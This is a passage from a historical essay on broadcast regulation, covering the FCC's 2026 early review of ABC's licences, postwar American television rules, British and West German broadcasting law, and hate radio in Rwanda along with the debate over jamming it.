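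On 27 April 2026 Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over another joke. The next day the FCC ordered the eight television stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal by 28 May, as Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026) reported. Their licences were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which ABC and its parent company, Disney, filed in August, notes that until that week the FCC had not ordered an early renewal in more than half a century.

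Under Carr, the FCC also reopened its 2002 decision to class ABC's daytime talk show *The View* as a genuine news programme, which exempted the show from the equal-time rule. On 16 July 2026 ABC chose not to show a speech by Trump on its main channel, and Trump used the speech to demand that ABC and NBC lose their licences. Carr then said that the FCC would consider ABC's choice in the renewal review. In October he also targeted stations that had aired fabricated election polls (Rowe, 2026, *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls*).

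The official reason for the early renewals was employment discrimination. In its *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the FCC told the court that it had spent a year investigating Disney's diversity policies and that Disney's answers were inadequate. It said that an established rule allows early renewals to help with investigations, and that the stations could stay on the air in the meantime. It also said that Carr had not made up his mind.

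On 25 November 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington ordered the FCC to halt the review until the case is decided, finding that ABC would probably succeed in showing that the review was retaliation for its speech. According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. She wrote that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his marching orders". Carr said that the FCC would appeal (Butts, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, 2026).

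ABC's lawyers told the court that the pressure had already changed its programmes. *The View* stopped inviting candidates in the months before the November 2026 elections. ABC put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, on YouTube instead of television. ABC needed to show that it had suffered harm, so it had a reason to blame the FCC for decisions that may have had several causes. But both decisions concerned interviews with candidates, which the equal-time dispute had made risky.

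The FCC has meanwhile been loosening its limits on ownership, a major concern for Congress in 1927. It voted 2–1 to abolish the rule that kept any one company's television stations from reaching more than 39 percent of the national audience (Law360, *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote*). It also scheduled a December 2026 vote on turning its local ownership limits into starting points for case-by-case review (Manfredi 2026, *FCC Sets December Vote to Update Ownership Rules*). With a fixed limit, a company knows in advance whether it may buy a station, but case-by-case review requires it to ask the commissioners, which gives it more reason to keep them happy.

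### Public duties in return for free spectrum

Carr defends the FCC's conduct with an argument that long predates his chairmanship. WGAU's *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (2026) quotes him saying that broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people". He argued that they get free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars and in exchange must operate in the public interest.

The best case for this bargain comes from Jackson, Mississippi. Civil rights groups had complained for years that the television station WLBT blacked out network news about the movement and kept Black speakers off the air. The FCC repeatedly refused them a hearing. In 1964 a coalition led by Everett Parker, a minister of the United Church of Christ, challenged the station's licence renewal. WLBT answered, as stations usually did, by listing public service from its own logs, but the coalition had secretly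 analysed its programmes and could show that the logs were inaccurate.

The FCC renewed the licence anyway, and the coalition appealed. In 1966 Judge Warren Burger, later chief justice of the United States, ruled that the public had a right to take part in renewal cases. He wrote that a licence was "a public trust subject to termination for breach of duty". WLBT's owner eventually lost the licence. If the licence could not have expired, the station's Black viewers would have had little power over the station.

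One reply is that most of the companies that use the airwaves no longer get them free. The buyer of a station pays the seller for the frequency, as RCA did when it bought WEAF, so only the first owner got it for nothing. If the public is still owed something, the government could charge rent, which would not require officials to judge programmes. But rent would not have helped viewers in Jackson, who wanted a station that reported on their lives.

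The objection to the bargain is that it gives officials leverage over their critics. Nix, Roosevelt, Kennedy, Johnson's campaign and Nixon's staff all used that leverage without needing to change the law first. A requirement that AI systems be politically neutral would raise the same question of who decides what counts as neutral.

Defenders can answer that courts restrain officials who go too far, as AliKhan did. That protection has improved since 1932, when judges had little sympathy for Shuler's claim to free speech. But it is slow. AliKhan ruled almost seven months after the FCC ordered the early renewals and three weeks after the elections in which *The View* had gone without candidates. It also depends on a company being willing to sue. In December 2024 Disney agreed to pay $16 million, including legal fees, to settle Trump's lawsuit against ABC News, although many lawyers thought Disney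 would have won.

A better answer may be to keep the bargain and write down what it requires. Coats (2026) reported in *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* that Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the FCC, wants a defined public interest standard. The rule against hoaxes shows that officials can write a narrow standard. A station breaks that rule only if it knowingly airs a false report of a crime or disaster and the broadcast directly causes substantial public harm that the station could have foreseen. Editors can check a script against the hoax rule before it airs, but until Carr commented they could not have known whether showing a president's speech online instead of on the main channel would count against a licence.

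## Television, 1936 to 1971

American law covered television while it was still only a laboratory demonstration, because the Radio Act of 1927 defined radio communication to include pictures. The Communications Act of 1934 did the same. Television stations therefore needed a licence from the FCC under the public interest test, just as radio stations did. According to Holt's *A History of Broadcast Regulations*, officials applied most of radio's principles to television, including the argument from spectrum scarcity.

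Television's regulatory lag is negative if measured to the first general statute, because that law predated television. It settled who could broadcast but had no rules for rigged quiz shows or cigarette commercials. Rules on quiz shows came two years after officials learned of the harm, rules on cigarette commercials after seven years, and binding rules for children's programmes after about 29 years.

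### Choosing a technical standard

In Britain, ministers only had to decide whether to give television to the BBC. In 1934 they put the question to a committee under Lord Selsdon, who had set the terms of the BBC's first charter when he was Sir William Mitchell-Thomson. In January 1935 the committee recommended that the BBC run the service and pay for it out of the existing licence fee. Regular broadcasts from Alexandra Palace in north London began on 2 November 1936. They reached only the area around London, and there were about 20,000 sets by the time war broke out and the BBC closed the service. It reopened in June 1946.

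The committee had left open how to send the pictures. The inventor John Logie Baird's company offered a system with 240 lines to the picture, and Marconi-EMI one with 405. The BBC used them in alternate weeks until February 1937, when it dropped Baird's. This three-month trial in front of a tiny audience set a standard that lasted 48 years, until the last 405-line transmitters closed in 1985.

The FCC worried about committing to one television system. Any radio set can pick up any station on its band, but a television set must scan the picture in step with the camera, so a set built for one system cannot show another's pictures. Long's *Television Network Development* explains that a committee warned the FCC in 1939 against freezing the technology too early. RCA, which had spent more than $9 million on television research, was pressing for permission to carry advertising.

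As a compromise, the FCC decided to let stations carry some advertising from September 1940 without setting a standard. RCA immediately began a campaign to sell its sets, and the FCC realised that whichever company sold the most would determine the standard by default. It withdrew the permission in May 1940, before it had taken effect. Collingridge later advised keeping technical options open, but in this case leaving the standard open would have let the biggest seller choose it.

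The FCC then asked a committee of industry engineers for a proposal, and in 1941 it adopted standards based largely on their work. Pictures would have 525 lines and run at 30 frames a second, in black and white only. Full commercial service could begin, but the war stopped production of sets in the spring of 1942. By September 1944 only six stations were on the air, for four hours a week.

### The freeze, 1948 to 1952

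After the war, the FCC gave television 13 channels in the very high frequency (VHF) band, later cut to 12. It knew these were too few for a competitive national system. The ultra high frequency (UHF) band had much more room, but moving television there would have hurt the companies that had already built stations.

By the autumn of 1948, television stations were interfering with each other and the channels were running out. On 30 September the FCC stopped processing applications for new stations. Time's *TV Thaw* reported that this freeze was supposed to last only a few months. But Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado pressed the FCC to deal with colour television first, and the hearings on it, which the FCC had expected to take three weeks, took a year. The FCC chose a system designed by CBS, but the Korean War delayed production and better technology made the system obsolete.

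The FCC issued its final plan, the Sixth Report and Order, on 11 April 1952 and began processing applications again on 1 July. The plan, described in the FCC's *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1953), added 70 UHF channels and made room for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities, about five times as many stations as the old channel table allowed. Stations sharing a VHF channel had to be at least 170 miles apart in the Northeast and 220 miles around the Gulf of Mexico. The FCC generally processed applications for the largest cities without a nearby station first, and Denver received the first three licences to build.

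The plan also reserved channels in 242 communities for non-commercial educational stations, a protection college radio stations had lacked in the 1920s. Frieda Hennock, the first woman on the commission, had campaigned for the reservations. But 162 of the 242 channels were in the UHF band, which almost no television set could receive.

The freeze most helped the owners of the 108 stations that already had permission to broadcast. They had no new competitors for almost four years, while the number of families with a set rose from 172,000 to 15.3 million, according to the Census Bureau's *Radio and Television*. Many also owned radio stations tied to CBS or NBC and tended to take television programmes from the same network. Long reports that CBS and NBC had no other competitors in 51 of the 63 areas with television service.

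Two weaker networks, ABC and DuMont, needed more stations to reach a national audience. DuMont, which made television sets and had no radio network, proposed its own plan to give most big cities at least four channels in the same band, which would have meant moving 20 working stations to UHF. The FCC refused, partly because it wanted every state to have some VHF channels. Broadcasting Telecasting (1952), a trade magazine, printed the FCC's reply, which predicted "healthy economic competition" under the agency's own table.

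When the FCC published its draft channel plan in 1951, Television Digest (1951), a trade newsletter, counted 281 cities with one or two commercial VHF channels and only eight with four or more. In most places there was no room for a third network on the channels people could watch. Senator John Bricker of Ohio obtained the companies' confidential accounts for 1954, and *The Network Monopoly* (Bricker, 1956) found that CBS and NBC, with the eight stations they owned, earned 46 percent of the industry's profit before tax. ABC and DuMont lost $4.8 million between them, and DuMont gave up its network in 1955.

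CBS and NBC would probably have led even without the freeze. At the end of 1948, before the freeze had much effect, 28 of the 50 working stations carried CBS programmes, 24 carried NBC's, 20 carried ABC's and 14 carried DuMont's (a station could carry several networks). Long thinks the FCC was trying to avoid hurting existing owners, not to destroy the smaller networks. But the FCC had said since 1940 that it wanted "genuine and healthy competition", and its protection of existing stations made competition much harder. Congress did not require new sets to receive UHF until 1962, ten years after the FCC had filled that band with stations.

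### Quiz shows, cigarettes and children's programmes

For harms caused by particular programmes, the useful measure is the time between officials learning of a harm and a binding rule against it.

| Harm | Officials knew by | Binding American rule | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged quiz shows | August 1958 | September 1960 | 2 years 1 month |
| Cigarette advertising | January 1964 | January 1971 | 7 years |
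| Neglect of children's programmes | May 1961 | October 1990 | 29 years |

Herbert Stempel won $49,500 on the NBC quiz *Twenty-One* in the autumn of 1956. He later told Congress that the show's producer, Dan Enright, had given him the questions and answers and taught him to bite his lip and pat his brow. History Matters' *A Sop to the Public at Large* reprints his testimony. Enright had sponsors to please and wanted close contests. In December he had Stempel lose to a new challenger, Charles Van Doren, by missing a question about a film Stempel had seen three times.

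Stempel took his story to the New York Post in February 1957, but the paper did not print it for fear of libel suits. The first official complaint came on 15 August 1958, when a contestant on another quiz, *Dotto*, went to a New York prosecutor, according to the Television Academy's *50th Anniversary of the Beginning of the Quiz Show Scandals* (2008). No law forbade rigging a quiz, but the Television Academy's *Twenty One* reports that nearly a hundred people lied to the grand jury to avoid embarrassment.

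Popular Electronics' *FCC Showdown* (1960) reported that the FCC refused the grand jury's requests for an affidavit and a witness, saying that it was busy with a general study of broadcasting. The judge then sealed the grand jury's report, and members of Congress suspected a cover-up. A House subcommittee held public hearings in October and November 1959, at which Van Doren confessed, and the FCC opened its own hearings in December.

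In the *Communications Act Amendments, 1960*, Congress made it a crime to fix a broadcast contest with intent to deceive the audience, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The law also required station staff to disclose payments they took for playing records, known as "payola" when kept secret. It let the FCC fine stations up to $1,000 a day and give them shorter licences, so the agency had penalties milder than closing a station.

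The ban on rigging was easy to pass because nobody defended the practice. NBC's president, Robert Kintner, proposed a criminal ban himself, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Prime-time quiz shows had also gone off the air by then. The networks avoided wider regulation by blaming sponsors and outside producers, and they used the scandal to take more control over programmes. The FCC still licensed stations but not networks.

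Cigarette advertising had much stronger defenders. The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, published a committee's report on the dangers of smoking on 11 January 1964. In 1965 Congress required a warning on cigarette packets, but the same law barred federal agencies from requiring one in advertisements until mid-1969.

John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, bypassed Congress by complaining to the FCC that a New York television station carried cigarette commercials without airing the case against smoking. In June 1967 the FCC agreed that the Fairness Doctrine applied, but limited its ruling to cigarettes. According to *Banzhaf v. FCC*, the agency reasoned that the commercials presented smoking as "socially acceptable and desirable, manly". Stations that carried them had to broadcast a significant number of anti-smoking messages, often without payment.

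By 1969 the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission were both considering stricter controls, and the limit on their powers was about to expire. That forced Congress to decide, and it passed a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, which President Nixon signed on 1 April 1970. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* notes that Congress moved the start from December to 2 January 1971 to accommodate televised events. Broadcasters sued, and a federal court in Washington upheld the ban in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971).

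Cigarette sales rose after the ban, but the free anti-smoking messages largely disappeared at the same time, so the rise doesn't show that the commercials had no effect. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who dissented in the broadcasters' case, argued that those messages had made television advertising unprofitable for the tobacco companies, which therefore had reason to welcome the law.

The seven-year figure is measured from the Surgeon General's report. The reference publisher EBSCO traces the pressure to restrict cigarette advertising to a 1939 study, and measuring from that study would make the delay more than 30 years.

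Children's programmes had no comparable report or scandal, so the starting date is harder to choose. In 1960 the FCC listed them among fourteen kinds of programme that usually served the public interest, but Holt points out that the agency said the list was not a "rigid mold". In May 1961 its new chairman, Newton Minow, told broadcasters that their schedules were a "vast wasteland" and complained about what they offered children, but stations could ignore both the list and his speech without breaking a rule.

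In 1970 a group of Massachusetts parents, Action for Children's Television, asked the FCC to require children's programmes and keep commercials out of them. The FCC issued guidelines in 1974 but stopped enforcing limits on commercials in 1984. Congress passed a bill in 1988, which President Reagan refused to sign. The Children's Television Act became law in October 1990, 20 years after the parents' petition. It limited commercials in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, and made service to children a factor in licence renewal.

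Public funding served children sooner than regulation did. The channels reserved in 1952 gave educational stations somewhere to broadcast, and in 1967 Congress created a corporation to fund them. *Sesame Street* began on those stations in 1969, 21 years before commercial stations had any binding duty to children.

### Britain's Television Act of 1954

The BBC had British television to itself until 1955. In 1951 a government committee recommended that the BBC keep its monopoly, but one member, the Conservative MP Selwyn Lloyd, dissented. His party won the election that autumn. Reith, by then in the House of Lords, compared the arrival of sponsored broadcasting to that of smallpox and the Black Death.

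The Television Act of 1954 created a public body, the Independent Television Authority, which owned the transmitters and hired private companies to supply programmes in each region. The companies earned their money by selling advertising time, but advertisers could not sponsor programmes and so control them, as they could in the United States. Commercials had to be clearly separate from everything else. News had to be accurate and impartial, and the companies had to treat political and industrial controversies with due impartiality. The new service opened in London on 22 September 1955.

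Members of Parliament modeled much of this on the BBC. The government appointed the authority's members, as it did the BBC's governors, and kept the power to forbid particular broadcasts. The authority had more control over the companies than the FCC had over American networks, because it chose them and could replace them when their contracts ended. In 1967 it replaced the company serving Wales and the west of England with a rival.

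Labour had opposed the Act in 1954, but the Labour government elected in 1964 left commercial television in place. By that test, Britain had a working settlement about nine years after commercial television went on the air.

### West German broadcasting and the 1961 ruling

Weimar officials had centralised German radio, and the Nazis then took over the whole system. After 1945 the Americans, British and French wanted to break it up in what became West Germany. They confiscated the stations and gradually returned them to German control as separate public companies. They also gave the companies the post office's transmitters and studios, so that the post office could not control the stations again. By 1961 there were nine companies, set up mostly by the states or by treaties between them, and they had cooperated on television since 1953.

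Each company had a supervisory council with members from political parties, churches, trade unions and other groups. The council could correct the managers, and no minister could give them orders. By contrast, the states had held most of the seats on Weimar's oversight committees.

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted a second television channel under federal control. His government discussed its plan with state premiers from his own Christian Democratic camp and largely bypassed the Social Democrats. When the premiers jointly made counter-proposals, Adenauer wrote back refusing any delay. His letter arrived on 25 July 1960, after he had signed the papers founding a company called Deutschland-Fernsehen. A federal minister held almost half the shares on behalf of the states, although no state had agreed to join. None ever did, and within a month the federal government owned the whole company.

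Hamburg and Hesse, both led by Social Democrats, took the government to court. On 28 February 1961, in the *First Television Case*, the Federal Constitutional Court found three violations of the constitution.

First, the judges held that the federal government could run transmitters, because the constitution gave it the postal and telecommunications system, but that organising broadcasting and making programmes belonged to the states. They applied this evenly and also struck down the northern broadcaster's exclusive right to build transmitters. Second, they held that the government had dealt unfairly with the states by negotiating with its party allies and then presenting everyone else with a company it had already set up.

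The third violation was of Article 5, which guarantees freedom of expression, and this part of the ruling has had the widest influence. The court held that neither the state nor any one social group may control broadcasting. Governing bodies must include all significant social groups and give them a say in the programmes as a whole. Broadcasters must follow binding principles that guarantee a minimum of balance, objectivity and mutual respect. State representatives may sit on the governing bodies, but the state may not dominate them directly or indirectly.

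These guarantees had to be in legislation. Adenauer's company already had programme principles and a supervisory council with seats for churches, employers and unions, but the federal government nominated up to ten of its fifteen members. The judges thought that even a perfectly neutral charter would not have been enough, because the government, as sole shareholder, could change it at any time. Papen had been able to rewrite Weimar's radio rules in 1932 without a vote in parliament for much the same reason.

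Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that newspapers did not need such rules, because readers could choose among many independent ones. Broadcasters were few, partly for technical reasons and partly because television cost so much. American courts relied on the shortage of frequencies, an argument that weakens as engineers find more channels, while the German argument from cost still holds. The ruling also allowed private broadcasters, as long as the law held them to comparable standards. It still supplied much of the framework when the court reviewed Lower Saxony's law on private broadcasting in 1986.

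Adenauer told parliament that his cabinet thought the 1961 ruling was wrong, but he obeyed it. The states set up the second channel themselves by treaty, and their broadcaster, ZDF, went on the air in 1963. The ruling was a serious political test, so West German television had a working settlement by 1961, about eight years after regular broadcasts began in 1952.

The 1961 ruling forbade the state to dominate broadcasting but did not define how many seats politicians could hold, and the states gave themselves a large share at ZDF. Dörr explains in *The Federal Constitutional Court's ZDF Ruling and Its Consequences* that in March 2014 the court found much of the ZDF treaty incompatible with broadcasting freedom. The court then capped the share of members close to the state at one third, 53 years after its first ruling.

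### Why the later rules were slow

Regulators could license television quickly because the institutions built for radio already divided up frequencies. Those institutions did much less to speed up rules on particular harms. The FCC had power over stations throughout the quiz-show scandal but did not act until a prosecutor and a congressional committee had. FCC chairman Newton Minow could embarrass broadcasters in 1961, but the public interest test was too vague to set how many hours of children's programming a station had to air. In each case people outside the agency had to push for action, and it took longest where the harm was hardest to prove and the industry had the most to lose.

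Britain's ban on television cigarette commercials shows that existing legal powers could shorten that wait. The Royal College of Physicians published its report on smoking in March 1962, and the government banned the commercials on 1 August 1965, three years and five months later. Ministers didn't need a new statute because a general broadcasting law had already given them power over television advertising. In the United States the decision went to Congress, which took twice as long.

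## Rwanda, 1991 to 2007

Rwanda's information minister already had the kind of power that British ministers used to ban cigarette commercials without a new law. A private radio station had signed an agreement not to incite hatred, and he twice called in its managers to tell them to keep to it. Soldiers killed him in April 1994, on the first day of the genocide, and the station stayed on the air until July.

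Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) first broadcast on 8 July 1993, almost 73 years after KDKA's election-night broadcast and nine months before the genocide. By then, other countries had tried licences, charters, supervisory councils and a treaty against incitement. That experience did little to protect Rwandans, because RTLM's founders belonged to the circle that controlled the army, the militias and much of the state.

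### A private station for the hardliners

About 85 percent of Rwandans were Hutu and 14 percent were Tutsi, according to *Broadcasting Genocide*, a report by the free-expression campaign group Article 19. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu general, had ruled since 1973 through a single party. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. Habyarimana also faced pressure at home and abroad to share power. Rwanda legalised opposition parties in mid-1991, and several joined a coalition government in April 1992.

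The number of independent newspapers grew to between 30 and 60 by 1994, according to *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014). But few people in the countryside could read them, so most Rwandans got their news only from the radio. About a third of households owned a radio in the 1991 census. Until 1993 the only stations based in the country were the government's Radio Rwanda and one run by the rebels.

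Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian, ran the state agency that controlled Radio Rwanda and regulated the press. In March 1992 Radio Rwanda repeatedly broadcast a false report that Tutsi were planning to murder Hutu leaders. Militias and local people then killed hundreds of Tutsi in the Bugesera region, south of the capital, Kigali. The opposition parties forced Nahimana out.

His removal shows that the coalition had some power over the state broadcaster, but it had much less over private stations such as RTLM, which Nahimana helped to found the next year. According to *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (Metzl, 1997), his partners included Félicien Kabuga, the president's financial adviser, who chaired the board; Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, who led the CDR, an extremist party with its own militia; and André Ntagerura, the minister of transport and communications. The station's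 eight employees had all worked for Radio Rwanda in its more extreme period.

Allowing private broadcasting usually weakens a government's control of the news, but in Rwanda it gave hardliners a way around the ministers who had just begun to restrain the state station. Unlike the Nazis, who had to take over a radio system that other people had built, the hardliners could build their own.

RTLM attracted listeners with pop music, gossip and phone-in programmes, and quickly became the most popular station in the country. Between songs, its presenters called the rebels *inyenzi* (cockroaches), often used the word for Tutsi in general, and accused named civilians of working for the enemy.

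### What officials did about the warnings

RTLM signed its agreement with the government in September 1993, almost three months after it went on the air. The judges at Nahimana's later trial described how the information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, tried to enforce it. He met RTLM's managers in November 1993 and February 1994 and complained that their programmes promoted hatred. The managers defended the programmes and changed nothing. To close the station, he would have needed the police or the army to act against friends of the president.

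The United Nations also had warnings. Bacre Waly Ndiaye, its investigator of unlawful killings, visited Rwanda in April 1993 and found the party militias "guilty of incitement to ethnic violence against the Tutsi". That August the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement, and the UN sent 2,500 peacekeepers to help carry it out.

On 11 January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York. An informant had told him about hidden weapons, lists of Tutsi to kill and a plan to murder Belgian peacekeepers. Dallaire wanted to raid the weapons stores. *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2001) recounts that Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, and his colleague Iqbal Riza refused because the mission's mandate was too limited. They told Dallaire to take the matter to President Habyarimana, although the people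 behind the plan were close to him.

On the evening of 6 April 1994 somebody shot down Habyarimana's plane. RTLM blamed Belgian troops. The next day the Presidential Guard killed the prime minister and, as the informant had predicted, ten Belgian peacekeepers. Rucogoza was also among the first to die. Belgium withdrew its soldiers, and on 21 April the Security Council voted to withdraw all but a small part of the force. By mid-July, when the rebels won the war, soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsi. Ferroggiaro puts the total death toll at nearly a million.

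During those three months RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi. It named people, said where to find them, and gave the number plates of cars in which people were trying to escape. Metzl describes two cases that suggest how closely the killers followed its broadcasts. A journalist whom RTLM had denounced phoned the station repeatedly, begging it to retract the denunciation, and survived after it did. Militiamen who had captured a mechanic freed him after RTLM called for his release.

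### The argument over jamming

Dallaire urged foreign governments to jam RTLM, that is, to transmit noise on its frequency so that radios couldn't pick it up. In late April the White House asked the Pentagon to look into jamming, and on 3 May the US Committee for Refugees, a private group, publicly called for it.

American officials weren't sure that RTLM was still on the air. In *Rwandan Radios*, Mann (1994) told a State Department colleague on 3 May that American monitors were listening from Nairobi, where they could hear only shortwave stations. RTLM apparently didn't use shortwave, so Washington had only second-hand information about it, including a report that rebel shelling had silenced it on 17 April.

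The next day George Moose, the senior State Department official for Africa, told a House subcommittee that the United States "probably would have gone forward" with jamming if the rebels had not hit the station first. After he left the room, Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch testified that RTLM was back on the air, using weaker mobile transmitters. Reuters' *Rwanda radio calls for murder* (1994) reported that she knew this from a call to Rwanda that Sunday, when she spoke to someone who was listening to the station.

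On 5 May Frank Wisner, the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told the White House that jamming would be "ineffective and expensive" and that helping the relief effort would be wiser. Senator Edward Kennedy reopened the question on 1 June. His *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (1994) described a day in mid-May when RTLM appealed for an end to the killing, apparently because a senior UN official was about to visit. Human rights groups saw a marked drop in deaths that day, and the killing resumed soon after the official left. The drop fits Kennedy's view that militias took their cues from the radio, but whoever told RTLM to change its tone may have given the militias the same order directly.

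The Pentagon set out its objections to jamming in a memo of 9 June, included in the Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994). The Pentagon argued that jamming from the ground outside Rwanda would not work. The only suitable aircraft, Commando Solo, cost about $8,500 an hour to fly, could not defend itself well, and would have to jam around the clock until the massacres stopped.

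Lawyers at the State Department and the Pentagon also thought that jamming by the United States alone would break international agreements on radio transmissions, which forbid countries to interfere with each other's stations. UN jamming would probably need a mandate under Chapter VII of the UN charter, which lets the Security Council authorise force without the country's consent. Officials also worried that whoever did the jamming would no longer look neutral.

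The cost objection is weak. At $8,500 an hour, continuous flying would have cost $204,000 a day. Yanagizawa-Drott cites a Pentagon estimate of about $4 million for the whole operation, enough for roughly 20 days. By 20 July the State Department was passing $19 million to the UN for the relief effort.

The lawyers had a better point, since the rules against interference made no exception for stations that incited murder. The 1936 convention on broadcasting would not have helped either, because RTLM was inciting Rwandans against other Rwandans. But governments, including the American one, chose not to provide a mandate. On 22 June the Security Council approved a Chapter VII operation by French troops, but RTLM kept broadcasting for about three more weeks. A French presidential adviser later said that France had been willing to stop the broadcasts but couldn't find the transmitter. Human Rights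 Watch rejected this claim.

Later writers disagree about how much the law mattered. Chad Hazlett (not the historian of American spectrum policy) calls it the primary reason for inaction in *Resistance to Genocidal Governments*. Metzl, who interviewed officials in 1996, considers it a significant reason, but a smaller one, alongside practical concerns. The documents support Metzl. Moose said the government would probably have gone ahead, and Wisner mainly objected that jamming cost too much and wouldn't work.

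Metzl argued that the United States should stop treating all jamming as a violation of free expression. He also proposed a UN unit that could monitor hate radio and, if necessary, jam it. *U.N. Hate-Radio Jamming Would Send Wrong Signal*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, opposed the unit but conceded that Rwanda was "as compelling a case for jamming as you can get". Officials planning an emergency shutdown of an AI service would also need to decide beforehand who has the authority to order it.

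American officials responded differently in July 1995, when a Hutu extremist station was broadcasting against Tutsi from near the Burundi-Zaire border. Pentagon staff suggested that, if local forces could not find and destroy the station, the United States should help Burundi's government buy jamming equipment and train people to use it. This would avoid most of the legal problem, because Burundi would do the jamming.

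### Measuring the effect of the broadcasts

Whether jamming would have saved lives depends on how much violence RTLM caused. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated this from differences in reception created by Rwanda's hills. He calculated what share of each village could receive RTLM from the station's two transmitters, a 1,000-watt one on Mount Muhe in the northwest and a 100-watt one in Kigali. He used the same terrain model that Adena and colleagues used for Germany.

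RTLM's founders may have put their transmitters where they expected the most support, so comparing the northwest with the south would be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages only with others in the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception came largely from hills that happened to block the signal. They were unrelated to the other village characteristics he could measure, such as population and distance to a main road.

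Nobody had reliable counts of deaths for every village, so he measured how many people took part in the violence. From 2001 Rwanda used community courts called gacaca to try people accused of crimes during the genocide. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people as organisers or members of militias and similar groups, and about 433,000 for less organised violence.

In villages with complete reception, the courts prosecuted 62 to 69 percent more people than in villages with none. Few villages had complete reception, so a better guide is that a one-standard-deviation increase in reception raised participation by 12 to 13 percent.

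Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, because courts could have been stricter in some places than in others. RTLM could not have influenced the courts, since it had closed years before they opened. Yanagizawa-Drott also examined a survey from 1999 and 2000 that asked women how many of their children had died. Women in villages with better reception had lost more children, mainly sons. He found this only among households that had lived in the same village during the genocide.

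He used Radio Rwanda as a placebo to test whether having a radio signal was enough to increase violence or make later prosecutions more likely. Villages that received it did not have more prosecutions. The government station had carried some propaganda against Tutsi, but it was much less extreme than RTLM and largely inactive in the first weeks of the genocide.

RTLM also increased violence where people couldn't hear it. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours within ten kilometres had good reception. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such effect beyond ten kilometres and none on individual violence. Killers interviewed by another researcher described militiamen arriving by vehicle from surrounding areas and pressing local people to join them.

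He then estimated how many people would have taken part if RTLM had never broadcast.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 (6,000 direct, 16,000 through spillovers) | 29% |
| Individual | 433,000 | about 28,000 | 6.5% |
| Total | 510,000 | 51,000 | 9.9% |

The individual figure is calculated from the percentage, and the parts do not quite add up to the total because of rounding. The spillover figure is the least certain, and the data are consistent with an effect only about a quarter as large as his central estimate. He also warns that estimating deaths from the number of participants is speculative. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths.

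The broadcasts had less effect where more people had been to primary school. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this was because people who could read could turn to less extreme newspapers, although schools had taught a history full of ethnic stereotypes. The effect on individual violence was also weaker where Tutsi made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed riskier.

### What perpetrators said, and who was listening

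In 2002, the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 perpetrators who had confessed and been sentenced, chosen at random from 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered a question about whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 percent said no. He reports in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that none named radio as the most important reason. Most had joined after someone approached them in person, usually a local official or a group of violent men going from house to house.

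Straus also compared the timing of the broadcasts with that of the killing. Most of the murders took place in April, but the most inflammatory RTLM programmes in the surviving transcripts date from mid-May onwards. Judges found about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place and an attack followed, nearly all around Kigali. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a small share of the attacks in a genocide that killed half a million people.

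The transcripts are a weak basis for conclusions about April. Straus had 34, covering about 35 hours of broadcasts, and only four were definitely from the first month of the genocide. RTLM broadcast 24 hours a day for the first ten days, or 240 hours in total. The convicts also had reasons to distort their answers, but most did not blame the radio, although it would have been an easy excuse.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. About 15 percent of those who answered in Straus's survey said radio had led them to take part, close to Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent, although the figures measure different things. If RTLM mostly persuaded militia leaders who then recruited others, the recruits would truthfully say that a neighbour had brought them in. The respondents who said radio had incited them had committed more violence and were more often leaders. Straus thinks they may have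 listened because they were already extreme, and concludes that RTLM's effect was marginal but real.

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide* (Danning, 2018) raises a different objection, that a signal at home is a poor proxy for listening. Gordon Danning worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group. Studies of Zambia and Kenya found that men carried radios to the fields, and most Rwandan farmland is on slopes, where reception is better. People also gathered to listen in bars and in each other's houses. One militiaman spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Adena and colleagues could compare signal strength with radio subscriptions in Germany, but Yanagizawa-Drott had no equivalent data for RTLM.

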